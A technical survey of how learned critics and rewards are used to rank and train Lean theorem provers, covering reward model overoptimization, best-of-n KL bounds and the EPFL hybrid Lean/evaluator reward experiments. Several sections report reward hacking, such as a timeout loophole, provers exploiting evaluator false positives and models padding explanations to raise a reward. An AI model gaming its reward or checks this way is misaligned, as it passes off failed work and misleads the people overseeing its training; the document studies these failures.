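Three changes to the reward each lowered STP-Lean's result on MiniF2F from 59.2%. Putting the tactic's advantage on all of its tokens gave 57.8%, and removing the first-error rule gave 58.2%. Crediting each tactic with the sum of all later rewards, as in the standard derivation, gave 57.5% and made training less stable.

Kim and Yun relate their reward to potential-based shaping but don't claim its guarantee. They show that for any single attempt, some potential produces the same tactic rewards. But each attempt would need a different potential. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, a failed attempt with three clean tactics and then an error requires a potential of 0.25 at the theorem's starting state. An attempt at the same theorem with eight clean tactics before the error requires 0.5 at that state. No single potential fits both, so the shaping guarantee doesn't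 apply.

Their handling of slow proofs may also have a loophole. An attempt that takes Lean more than 15 seconds counts as a failure, with its tactic rewards set to zero. In a group of failures, zero is better than −0.05 or −0.1, so a proof that times out gets a smaller penalty than one with an error. Kim and Yun don't report whether the prover learned to exploit this.

### Legal tactics and progress

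As in a search, Lean's errors identify illegal tactics but don't rank the legal ones. Suppose the prover attempts the "P or Q" theorem with `intro q`, `left` and `exact q`. Lean reports an error only at the third tactic, so the rewards are −0.05, −0.05 and −0.1. The mistake was `left`, but it gets the same reward as `intro q`, which every correct proof of this theorem needs in some form. The outcome reward can correct this if another attempt in the group chooses `right` and succeeds. If every attempt fails, the rewards don't distinguish `left` from `right`.

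Kim and Yun describe a longer example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad. The problem asks for every function f that satisfies a given equation for all integers a and b. Their trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the equation, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic, which failed. Only the `omega` call got the larger penalty, because the substitutions were legal, although they made no progress either: no finite list of examples could settle the question, and `omega` can't reason about an unknown function.

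When every attempt in a group fails, the prover can reduce its penalties by choosing tactics that rarely cause errors, and a useless assumption never causes one. As with Reap's step count, the reward measures the wrong thing. Lean correctly identifies the tactics that fail, but whether a tactic is legal is a poor measure of progress toward a proof.

Ji and colleagues tried to measure progress directly, with a formula based on the number of open goals before and after each tactic:

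$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{goals after}}{\text{goals before}}\right).$$

The prover received this reward only when the whole proof succeeded. It then solved 67.2% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts, compared with 68.4% when the reward depended only on whether the proof succeeded. The difference is about three problems and could be due to chance. An obvious weakness of the formula is that a tactic that starts an induction earns nothing, however necessary it is, because it turns one goal into two. Choosing `right` also earns nothing, because one goal remains before and after it.

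## The same reward model under best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning

A fair comparison of ranking and rewarding needs the same critic in both roles. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made this comparison in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using GPT-3 models that answered everyday instructions. Their critics were reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

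Gao and colleagues used best-of-n selection for ranking, which samples n answers and returns the one with the highest score, and PPO for training. Human judges would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Best-of-n and PPO then used only a proxy's scores, and the gold model was used to measure the results.

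Under both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy's score kept rising, a pattern called overoptimization. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", which the gold model scored 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90 and the gold model −0.34. Scores for single questions are noisier than the average, though. The proxy's top choice among 30,000 answers was a pothole, which the gold model scored 0.55, above the sponge. The gold model is also a learned critic, so it can make errors too.

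### The KL of best-of-n

Gao and colleagues measured optimization pressure by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy π and under the original policy π_ref:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, the KL depends only on n. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the policy's answers that score below it. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by the derivative of uⁿ, and

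$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This formula gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Beyond the first few nats, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many samples. Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate its KL from the trained policy's answers.

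### The fitted curves

KL grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy, so Gao and colleagues described their results in terms of d = √KL. If R is the gain in the average gold score, the curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{bon}} - b_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a_{\text{RL}} - b_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The coefficient a sets the early gain, and b sets how fast overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e times its peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL, so its decline is more gradual. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

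Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying different shapes on the data, so a good fit alone proves little. But they chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the scores well when they extended selection to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Policy size made less difference, and the gold score peaked at almost the same KL with 6 billion parameters as with 1.2 billion.

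Random noise in the critic can't explain the fall. If the proxy's score is the true quality X plus independent noise Z, and both are normally distributed, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variances, selection raises true quality by half as much as it raises the proxy score. When true quality falls instead, Gao and colleagues attribute this mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality.

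### Slower per nat, but many more nats

At the same KL divergence from the initial policy, reinforcement learning overoptimized the reward model less than best-of-n selection did, but it also needed more KL to reach the same improvement. This complicates the simple contrast between ranking with a critic and training against it, because training looks less prone to overoptimization when the two are compared at equal KL.

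But training usually produces a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n. Doubling n adds only about 0.7 nats, whereas doubling the number of training steps roughly quadrupled the KL in the PPO runs without a KL penalty.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the experiment with open models and reported KL divergences for both best-of-n and PPO. Their largest selection, n = 12,500, came to 8.4 nats and took about 700 GPU hours to run on 1,000 prompts. Most of their PPO runs stayed under 150 nats. They warn that the two scales differ. The difference could be large, because their PPO estimate is half the average squared log-ratio. If every answer had a log-ratio of 17, the KL would be 17 nats, but this estimate would give about 145. Reaching even 17 nats with best-of-n would be impractical, because it would take about 66 million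 samples per prompt.

Some of the KL that training adds is unrelated to the critic. Suppose a prover names each new hypothesis `h` or `k` with equal probability, and training happens to make it always choose `h`. In a proof with ten hypotheses, this change adds 10 × ln 2 = 6.9 nats, as much as choosing the best of 2,800 samples, but it doesn't affect the proof's validity or, presumably, its score. Other changes can add little KL but have a large effect on both. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that KL is suitable for comparing runs of one method, but not different methods.

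The curves for the two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but then reached a higher gold score than best-of-n. Training against a flawed critic can thus give the better result if it stops in time. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy score doesn't show when the gold score peaks. A prover's developers have an advantage because they can have the kernel check a sample of proofs during training.

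Coste and colleagues found overoptimization easier to prevent in best-of-n selection than in reinforcement learning. They trained five reward models and used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Either rule stopped overoptimization in best-of-n, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, either rule only reduced overoptimization, and stopping it also required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

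### Later results on best-of-n

The formula for best-of-n's KL is an upper bound, and it is exact only if no two answers tie and each answer has a negligible probability. If the original policy always gives the same answer, the KL is zero for every n. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter bounds for the discrete outputs of language models. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses the original bound to argue that best-of-n applies the same pressure with every reward model at a given n, but the actual KL can differ between reward models. For example, a reward model that scores every answer the same doesn't change the policy, so the KL is zero.

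Best-of-n can also overoptimize at modest values of n. In *APLOT* (2025), several reward models stopped improving the gold score, or began to lower it, beyond a KL divergence of 2 nats, which corresponds to about 19 samples. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models with up to 405 samples. The conventional model scored its chosen answers higher than the other two scored theirs, but its answers had the lowest gold scores. A low KL divergence therefore does not rule out overoptimization when the critic is weak.

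*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) relates the useful amount of pressure to the critic's training data. It finds that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K passes a level set by log M, more optimization stops helping. Doubling that level requires squaring the number of comparisons, from 1,000 to a million, for example. The formula fits well for both best-of-n and a smoother form of optimization, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

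*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer selection rule, which picks each of the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(score/β) instead of always taking the top one. *Compile to Compress* uses a similar rule to pick nodes in its search tree. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the softer rule reduced the decline.

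Soft selection also connects the two uses of a critic. As n grows, its output approaches the distribution

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(\text{score}(y)/\beta\big).$$

This is also the policy that maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence, which is the objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Selection and training can therefore produce the same outputs, with β setting how strongly both favor high scores.

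### One flawed critic in both uses

Suppose 10% of a prover's attempts at a theorem are valid proofs, which the critic scores 0.7. Another 1% are attractive failures, which it scores 0.9, and the remaining 89% are plain failures, which it scores 0.2. The critic badly misjudges only the attractive failures. The table shows what best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning each produce from this policy before the kernel checks anything.

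| Procedure | Valid proofs | Attractive failures | Plain failures | Average score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10.0% | 1.0% | 89.0% | 0.26 | 0 |
| Optimum, β = 0.2 | 49.9% | 13.6% | 36.5% | 0.54 | 0.83 |
| Optimum, β = 0.1 | 55.6% | 41.1% | 3.3% | 0.77 | 2.37 |
| Optimum, β = 0.05 | 15.5% | 84.5% | 0.0% | 0.87 | 3.82 |
| Best of 16 | 69.6% | 14.9% | 15.5% | 0.65 | 1.48 |
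| Best of 64 | 52.5% | 47.4% | 0.1% | 0.79 | 2.70 |
| Best of 256 | 7.6% | 92.4% | 0.0% | 0.88 | 4.16 |

At β = 0.1, for example, the three classes have weights of 0.10e⁷, 0.01e⁹ and 0.89e², and each class's share is its weight divided by the total. The KL of best-of-n is below the bound here because attempts in the same class tie.

Under reinforcement learning, the average score keeps rising as β falls, but the share of valid proofs peaks at about 60%, near β = 0.13, and then drops. Under best-of-n, the average score also keeps rising with more samples, while the share of valid proofs peaks at 73% with 23 samples and then drops. So if nothing checks the output, ranking by this critic fails in much the same way as training on it.

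More samples alone don't solve this. Aminian and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far best-of-n can fall short of the best possible policy. Part of this bound shrinks to zero as n grows, but another part depends on the critic's largest error and does not shrink. The bound is too loose to guarantee anything for this critic, because the second part alone is more than ten times the largest possible shortfall.

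The kernel makes the difference, because a prover can submit more than one candidate. Suppose it ranks 16 attempts and has the kernel check the top two. It succeeds if the batch contains at least one valid proof and at most one attractive failure:

$$\big(0.99^{16}-0.89^{16}\big) + 16(0.01)\big(0.99^{15}-0.89^{15}\big) = 0.806.$$

Checking the two attempts the critic picks would succeed about 81% of the time, compared with 19% for two attempts picked at random. Checking all 16 would succeed 81.5% of the time, so using the critic saves 14 checks and lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point.

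Selecting from a larger batch now increases the number of checks needed rather than reducing the number of proofs found. A batch of 256 attempts contains an average of 2.6 failures that the reward model scores above the correct proofs, so checking only the top two attempts finds a proof just 27% of the time. Checking the top ten finds one more than 99.9% of the time.

Training builds the new mix of attempts into the prover's weights. At β = 0.05, a batch of 16 contains about 14 attractive failures, so ranking them with the same critic and checking the top two almost never succeeds. Still, 15.5% of attempts are valid, which is more than before training, and checking all 16 without the critic would succeed 93% of the time. But once β is below about 0.044, the trained prover writes fewer valid proofs than the original. At β = 0.03, only 1.3% of its attempts are valid, and checking all 16 succeeds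 only 18% of the time.

These figures describe the end point of training, and a real run may stop well before it. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* uses a penalty of 0.005, for example, but its reward models score on a different scale from this critic.

### Perfect ranking and slow teaching

In the example, the critic mistakenly ranks attractive failures above valid proofs. Correcting the ranking is enough for best-of-n but may not be enough for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves both claims.

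In best-of-n selection, a critic that orders every pair of outputs correctly picks a best candidate from any set. The sizes of the gaps between scores don't affect the choice, just as they don't affect the order of a best-first queue.

The size of a policy gradient update depends on the gaps between rewards. In the previous section's choice between `left` and `right`, rewards of 0 and 1 gave a gradient of −0.25. Rewards of 0.500 and 0.501 would rank the tactics the same way but give a gradient of −0.00025.

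Razin and colleagues generalize this through reward variance, meaning how much the scores vary across the outputs that the policy is likely to write. Low variance makes the gradient small. That alone doesn't prove training will be slow, since the gradient could grow quickly once training starts. They show that it can't, because the higher derivatives are small as well. For any chosen improvement in true reward, the time needed is at least proportional to

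$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the initial policy}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

Reinforcement learning can be arbitrarily slow even with a critic that ranks every output correctly, if the critic gives nearly the same score to every output the policy is likely to write. Learning can be faster with an almost completely inaccurate critic that scores one good output far above the rest, even if it gets the order of all the others wrong. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy that has a separate weight for every output and is trained with exact gradients.

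Replacing the flawed critic in the three-class example shows the trade-off. The new critic scores valid proofs 0.52, attractive failures 0.51 and plain failures 0.50. It ranks the classes correctly, so the best of 16 is valid whenever the batch contains a valid proof, which happens 81.5% of the time. But the variance of its scores is about 730 times smaller than the flawed critic's. If each class has a single weight, the first update raises the share of valid proofs about 26 times faster with the flawed critic. With β = 0.1, the optimum for the new critic has only 11.9% valid proofs, compared with 55.6% for the flawed one. The new critic does better when the penalty β is very small. At β = 0.002, its optimum is 99.9% valid proofs, while the flawed critic's is almost entirely attractive failures.

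Razin and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on general instructions. A high-quality reward model provided the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from other models, and made one more by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores without changing their order. They normalized them all to a common scale. The table shows four of the seven reward functions, with accuracy measured on pairs of the policy's own answers.

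| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed critic raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and overall accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward functions, one of which was built to have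 perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy won't apply in general.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but it also multiplies the noise in the sampled gradient, and it didn't change the trends in the team's preliminary runs. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, but as described earlier, this also magnifies a critic's errors.

The kernel checks proofs with perfect accuracy, but its verdicts can have low variance. The variance is 0.25 on a theorem where half of the prover's attempts succeed, but 0.0099 where 1% do. On such hard theorems, a critic whose scores vary widely can speed up learning, whether or not the variation is accurate.

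### What carries over to proof search

The reward models in these experiments judged finished answers, and no kernel or other later check could reject a bad one, so overoptimized ranking gives the user a worse answer. In theorem proving, the kernel rejects a bad proof and the search can continue. The measured curves are therefore more relevant to training on a critic's scores than to the results of a search. Even for training, they may not transfer exactly, because a proof is either valid or not, while the gold score varies smoothly.

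The formula for best-of-n's KL also assumes n independent samples from a fixed policy. A tree search uses earlier scores to decide where to sample next, so it can apply more pressure than its sample count suggests. Suppose a prover writes a proof of ten tactics, and at each step it samples eight tactics and keeps the one whose resulting state scores highest. The KL can reach

$$10\left(\log 8 - \tfrac{7}{8}\right) = 12.0 \text{ nats},$$

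using only 80 sampled tactics. Choosing among whole proofs would take about 460,000 of them to reach the same figure. A real search is less extreme than this, because it keeps the other branches and can return to them. But a search with a few thousand critic calls isn't equivalent to best-of-n with a few thousand samples, and its KL has no simple formula.

Gao and colleagues expect that the curves may not hold for stronger policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The policies they studied were too weak to do this.

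## The same Lean evaluator as ranker and as reward: the EPFL experiments

A second learned model supplied the true scores in the GPT-3 experiments, but Lean can supply them for formal proofs. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, trained three models to predict whether Lean would accept a finished proof (*Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, 2026). They used the predictions to rank proofs for checking and, separately, as part of the reward in GRPO, the policy-gradient method that compares attempts at the same theorem.

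The EPFL experiments were meant to save time. At each training step, 64 Lean workers took about 420 seconds to check 1,024 attempts, which was 40% of the step's time.

### Three predictors of Lean's verdict

The training data contain 4.84 million Lean programs. Lean checked every program and labelled 44.8% of them valid. Milikic and colleagues started from public collections of theorems and proofs, trained a prover on the valid proofs, and sampled more attempts from it to get enough failures.

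The smallest evaluator, ModernBERT, has 395 million parameters and gives each program a validity score in a single pass. It reads at most 8,192 tokens. For longer programs, it reads only the first 2,048 and the last 6,144, so it misses any error in between.

The one-token model has 8 billion parameters and answers "true" or "false". Its score is the probability of "true" when those are the only two options.

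The cascade adds a feedback model with 4 billion parameters to the one-token model, which first rejects every proof that scores below 0.5. The feedback model then copies out each remaining program and inserts the goal states and error messages it predicts Lean would produce. The cascade accepts a proof only if both models do, so the feedback model can remove false positives but can't restore a valid proof that the one-token model rejected.

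In one of its mistakes, the feedback model predicted that an invalid proof about groups was valid. The proof applied a lemma called `orderOf_conj`, which has a plausible name but doesn't exist. Lean stopped at that step, but the feedback model continued as if it had worked.

Milikic and colleagues tested the evaluators on 68,932 attempts by three public provers at problems from MiniF2F and ProofNet. Of these attempts, 40.8% were valid. Their paper doesn't list false-positive rates for this benchmark, but the rates in the table follow from its accuracy and correlation figures.

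| Evaluator | Accuracy | False-positive rate | AUROC | Proofs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 58.6% | 69% | 0.862 | 264 |
| One-token, threshold 0.5 | 75.2% | 41% | 0.905 | 4.9 |
| One-token, threshold 0.86 | 83.1% | 24% | 0.905 | 4.9 |
| Cascade | 87.8% | 19% | not given | 3.5 |

AUROC is the probability that a random valid proof scores higher than a random invalid one, with ties counting half. The speeds are for one H100 GPU. The 64 Lean workers checked 0.84 proofs per second on the same benchmark.

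Rejecting every proof would give an accuracy of 59.2%, slightly better than ModernBERT's. ModernBERT accepts nearly all the valid proofs, but also more than two thirds of the invalid ones.

All three evaluators judge whole proofs. None learned to estimate how close an unfinished proof is to completion, so they can rank finished attempts but can't replace the critics that guide a tactic-by-tactic search.

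### Ranking attempts for Lean to check

Milikic and colleagues tested ranking by replaying recorded attempts. They put each prover's attempts at a given problem into one pool and measured how often the first few checks would find a valid proof. The cascade ranks the proofs it accepts above the rest and orders the accepted proofs by the one-token score. A ProofNet pool has 27 attempts on average, and 173 of the 1,001 pools contain a valid proof. The table gives the share of those 173 pools in which each ordering finds a valid proof.

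| Checks per pool | Random order | One-token model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 52.6% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 63.2% | not given | 72.3% |
| 8 | 87.7% | not given | 89.6% |

With one check, the cascade finds a valid proof in about 16 more pools than random order does. With eight checks, the difference is about three pools.

The lead has to shrink eventually, because any order finds the valid proof once Lean has checked the whole pool. If a pool has m attempts and v of them are valid, k random checks find a valid one with probability

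$$1-\binom{m-v}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}.$$

If 13 of the 27 attempts in a pool are valid, the chance of finding a valid one by checking at random is 48% with one check and 99.9% with eight, so ranking could add almost nothing when eight checks are allowed. If only three are valid, the chances fall to 11% and 67%, so a good ranking could still help.

The cascade's lead also can't exceed the share of pools in which random order fails to find a valid proof. That share is 52.1% with one check, 36.8% with two and 12.3% with eight, and the lead equals 18%, 25% and 15% of it, respectively. The lead therefore falls from 9.3 points with one check to 1.9 with eight mainly because random order misses fewer pools.

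MiniF2F problems are easier, and the cascade's lead over random order is smaller even after one check. One check finds a valid proof in 83.9% of solvable pools with the cascade and 79.3% in random order. With four checks, the figures are 95.2% and 92.2%.

Fewer checks don't necessarily mean less time. At the benchmark's average speeds, the cascade needs about eight seconds to score 27 attempts on one GPU, and the Lean workers could check six or seven attempts in that time. Checking attempts in random order finds a valid proof in 87.7% of solvable pools after eight checks, compared with 57.2% for the cascade after one check. On this hardware, ranking makes most sense when Lean checking time is much scarcer than GPU time.

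As in a proof search, an evaluator error here wastes some of Lean's time but doesn't change the prover.

### Rewards from Lean and predictions for the rest

During training, the prover writes eight attempts at each of 128 problems per step. Lean and the evaluator then start work on them at the same time. When the evaluator finishes, Lean stops, and attempt i gets the verdict

$$\tilde y_i=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the attempt fails a basic check,}\\ y_i & \text{if Lean's verdict is ready,}\\ \hat y_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

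where y is Lean's verdict and ŷ is the evaluator's prediction. The basic checks catch missing code and forbidden commands such as `sorry`, so a prediction can't reward those. With the cascade, scoring takes about 90 seconds, by which time Lean has judged about 43% of the attempts. The evaluator decides the rest.

The whole step takes about 720 seconds instead of 1,050, or 31% less. One epoch is about 170 steps, so a one-epoch run saves roughly 125 GPU-hours. Training the cascade's two models took 728 GPU-hours, so it takes about six such runs to save that much.

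Every run started from the same 8-billion-parameter prover and lasted one epoch. The table gives results on all 488 MiniF2F problems, including the validation half. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved in one attempt, and pass@32 is the share solved within 32.

| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean only, 60-second limit per proof | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Hybrid with the cascade | 62.2% | 72.4% |
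| Hybrid with the cascade, second run | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Lean only, 13-second limit per proof | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Cascade alone | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Hybrid with the one-token model | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Hybrid with ModernBERT | 48.4% | 63.1% |

With the cascade, the hybrid reward gave almost the same pass@1 as Lean alone. The 13-second limit, a simpler way to save the same amount of time, lowered pass@1 by 2.6 points. With a short limit, valid proofs that are slow to check earn no reward, and this happens to some extent even at 60 seconds. When Milikic and colleagues gave 870 timed-out attempts up to 600 seconds, Lean finished checking 797 of them and accepted 58%. The cascade had accepted 80% of those valid proofs, so the hybrid reward can credit some proofs that Lean doesn't check in time.

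Using the cascade for every attempt lowered pass@1 by 3.2 points compared with the first hybrid run. The Lean verdicts in the hybrid therefore seem to matter, and they add no waiting time because Lean runs in parallel with the evaluator.

When the one-token model ranked the proofs, one check found a valid proof in 52.6% of solvable ProofNet pools, up from 47.9%. As a hybrid reward, though, the model produced a worse prover than Lean alone did, even with the 13-second limit. The prover trained with ModernBERT solved about 26 fewer problems with one attempt than it had before training. Only Lean judged the proofs in these final tests, so the losses are in the provers' weights and can't come from evaluator errors during testing.

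The pass@32 results are harder to interpret. Training on Lean alone raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) reports a similar pattern in formal theorem proving and attributes it to GRPO reinforcing proofs the prover already writes often while neglecting rare valid ones. The hybrid with the cascade lowered pass@32 less than Lean alone, but only by about four or five problems, and Lean alone was run only once with the 60-second limit. The ModernBERT reward lowered pass@32 by almost ten points, so noise in the reward doesn't protect it in general.

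### False positives during training

To see how the evaluators' errors changed, Milikic and colleagues continued the hybrid runs to step 250 and later obtained Lean labels for every attempt at three of those steps. The Lean share is the proportion of attempts that Lean judged before the evaluator finished.

| Evaluator in the hybrid | False-positive rate at steps 25, 125, 250 | Lean share at steps 25, 125, 250 |
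|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 17.8%, 25.7%, 28.9% | 42.8%, 42.8%, 43.7% |
| One-token, threshold 0.86 | 37.0%, 56.9%, 74.1% | 41.9%, 40.2%, 40.1% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6%, 99.3%, 99.6% | 36.7%, 28.5%, 33.4% |

The last measurement was taken about 80 steps after the checkpoints in the previous table, so it can't explain their scores. The rates also cover every attempt, including those where Lean supplied the reward, so the evaluator's mistake made no difference.

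Milikic and colleagues call the drift in the two weaker evaluators consistent with reward hacking, in which the prover learns to exploit their errors. ModernBERT accepted about 69% of invalid proofs on the benchmark before anyone trained a prover against it, and 87.6% at step 25 of training, so most of the false positives in its final rate of 99.6% don't need an exploit to explain them. Still, the share of invalid proofs it rejected fell sharply, from 12.4% to 0.7% in 100 steps.

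ModernBERT's accuracy is better evidence of how many attempts were valid. By step 125, it accepted nearly every attempt, so its accuracy of 29.0% was almost equal to the share of valid attempts. At step 25, its accuracy was 58.2%. If it accepted valid proofs at least as often as invalid ones, between 52% and 61% of the attempts were valid.

The prover's real success rate on its training problems had therefore fallen by at least 23 percentage points. Each step uses different problems, but with 128 problems per step, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Over the same 100 steps, the share of attempts that ModernBERT would accept rose from somewhere between 88% and 94% to more than 99%. This is overoptimization, as in the GPT-3 experiments.

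### Harder failures or learned exploits

The false-positive rate can also rise simply because a better prover makes less obvious mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) compares language models as judges of solutions from weaker and stronger models. Weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their mistakes easy to spot, while strong ones tend to carry an early mistake through consistently, so the wrong solution looks sound. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that the share of wrong solutions rejected in *Variation in Verification* fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger.

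The false-positive rate can rise even if the prover never learns to write more deceptive proofs. Suppose 50 of 100 attempts are valid, 40 are crude failures that the evaluator rejects, and 10 are subtle failures that it accepts. The false-positive rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If training turns 20 of the crude failures into valid proofs, the rate rises to 10 out of 30, or 33%, even though the evaluator still accepts the same 10 invalid proofs.

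This could explain much of the cascade's drift from 17.8% to 28.9%, since its prover did improve. The cascade's rate also varies between sets of proofs. It was 19% on the benchmark and 11.6% on another set of about 23,500 training attempts. The published figures don't show whether the number of accepted invalid proofs went up.

ModernBERT's case is different because its prover got worse. Accepted invalid proofs increased from 34–42% of all attempts at step 25 to 71% at step 125, so the rate didn't rise just because crude failures disappeared.

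The one-token model falls between the two. Its combined rate of accepting invalid proofs and rejecting valid ones rose from 19% of attempts at step 25 to 40% at step 250. Unless it also started rejecting far more valid proofs, it accepted roughly twice as many invalid ones. The prover trained against it still finished the first epoch 3.8 points above its starting score, so the training improved the prover even though many of the rewards were wrong.

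### Why random errors don't explain the loss

An evaluator that accepts almost everything might provide no training signal, since GRPO learns nothing from a group with equal rewards. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) observed this on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. They trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. One reward checked only whether the answer gave the right decision. Nearly every answer did, so 137 of 150 training steps provided no signal, and the quality of the explanations drifted from 0.731 to 0.714.

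In the ModernBERT run, Lean still separated some valid attempts from invalid ones, so the reward had some signal left. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide a way to estimate how much. In their model of GRPO, the direction of learning depends on

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}.$$

The share of wrong answers shrinks if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and grows if J is negative. Experiments on code generation with artificial errors reproduced the change at zero. The model assumes that errors are random among right answers and among wrong answers.

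At step 125, ModernBERT's own J was at most 0.007, but Lean checked 28.5% of the attempts. If those were a random sample, the hybrid would reward nearly all valid proofs and about 71% of invalid ones, giving a J of 0.29. Random errors at that level should slow the prover's progress but not push it below its starting point. The prover did fall below it, which suggests that the hybrid rewarded some kinds of invalid proof more often than others.

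The hybrid rule itself may have encouraged proofs that are slow to check. When the evaluator accepts nearly everything, an invalid attempt loses its reward mainly if Lean finishes checking it before the cutoff. Suppose all eight attempts at a theorem are invalid and Lean rejects two of them in time. Those two get an advantage of −1.73, while the other six get a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.58. Training then favors slow-to-check proofs if Lean tends to reject the failures it can check quickly.

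ModernBERT's Lean share fell from 36.7% to 28.5%, then partly recovered. This is consistent with proofs becoming slower to check but doesn't prove it, because Milikic and colleagues don't report how checking times changed. The Lean share also complicates the comparison between evaluators, because ModernBERT decided up to 72% of the rewards in its run and the cascade only about 57%, so ModernBERT's errors could do more harm.

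### What direct evidence of hacking would look like

Arunkumar and colleagues had stronger evidence from another run. The reward there went up if an explanation mentioned enough facts to settle the decision, but it didn't penalize irrelevant ones, and the models started padding their explanations. In one late example, the explanation cites eight facts when only three matter. The reward rose to 0.940 while the true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues had predicted this behavior, and it matches a known gap in the reward.

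Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, used a setup close to the EPFL hybrid, but for ordinary math answers. Fixed rules judged each answer first, and a language model rechecked those the rules rejected. Training with an off-the-shelf model in this role gave an average accuracy of 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. They then fine-tuned a model of the same kind to judge answers better, which improved its precision and recall, but training with it gave only 55.6%. They compared its rewards with GPT-4o's verdicts and identified this as reward hacking, in which the policy produced patterns that the verifier wrongly accepted.

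Huang and colleagues also found that models that write out their reasoning before judging were easy to fool with empty or garbled text, while models that gave a direct verdict were much harder to fool. At EPFL, however, the two direct classifiers drifted most, and the cascade, which generates predicted feedback, held up best. Huang and colleagues' verifiers had a correct answer to compare against, while the EPFL evaluators had only the proof. The type of model therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an evaluator will withstand training.

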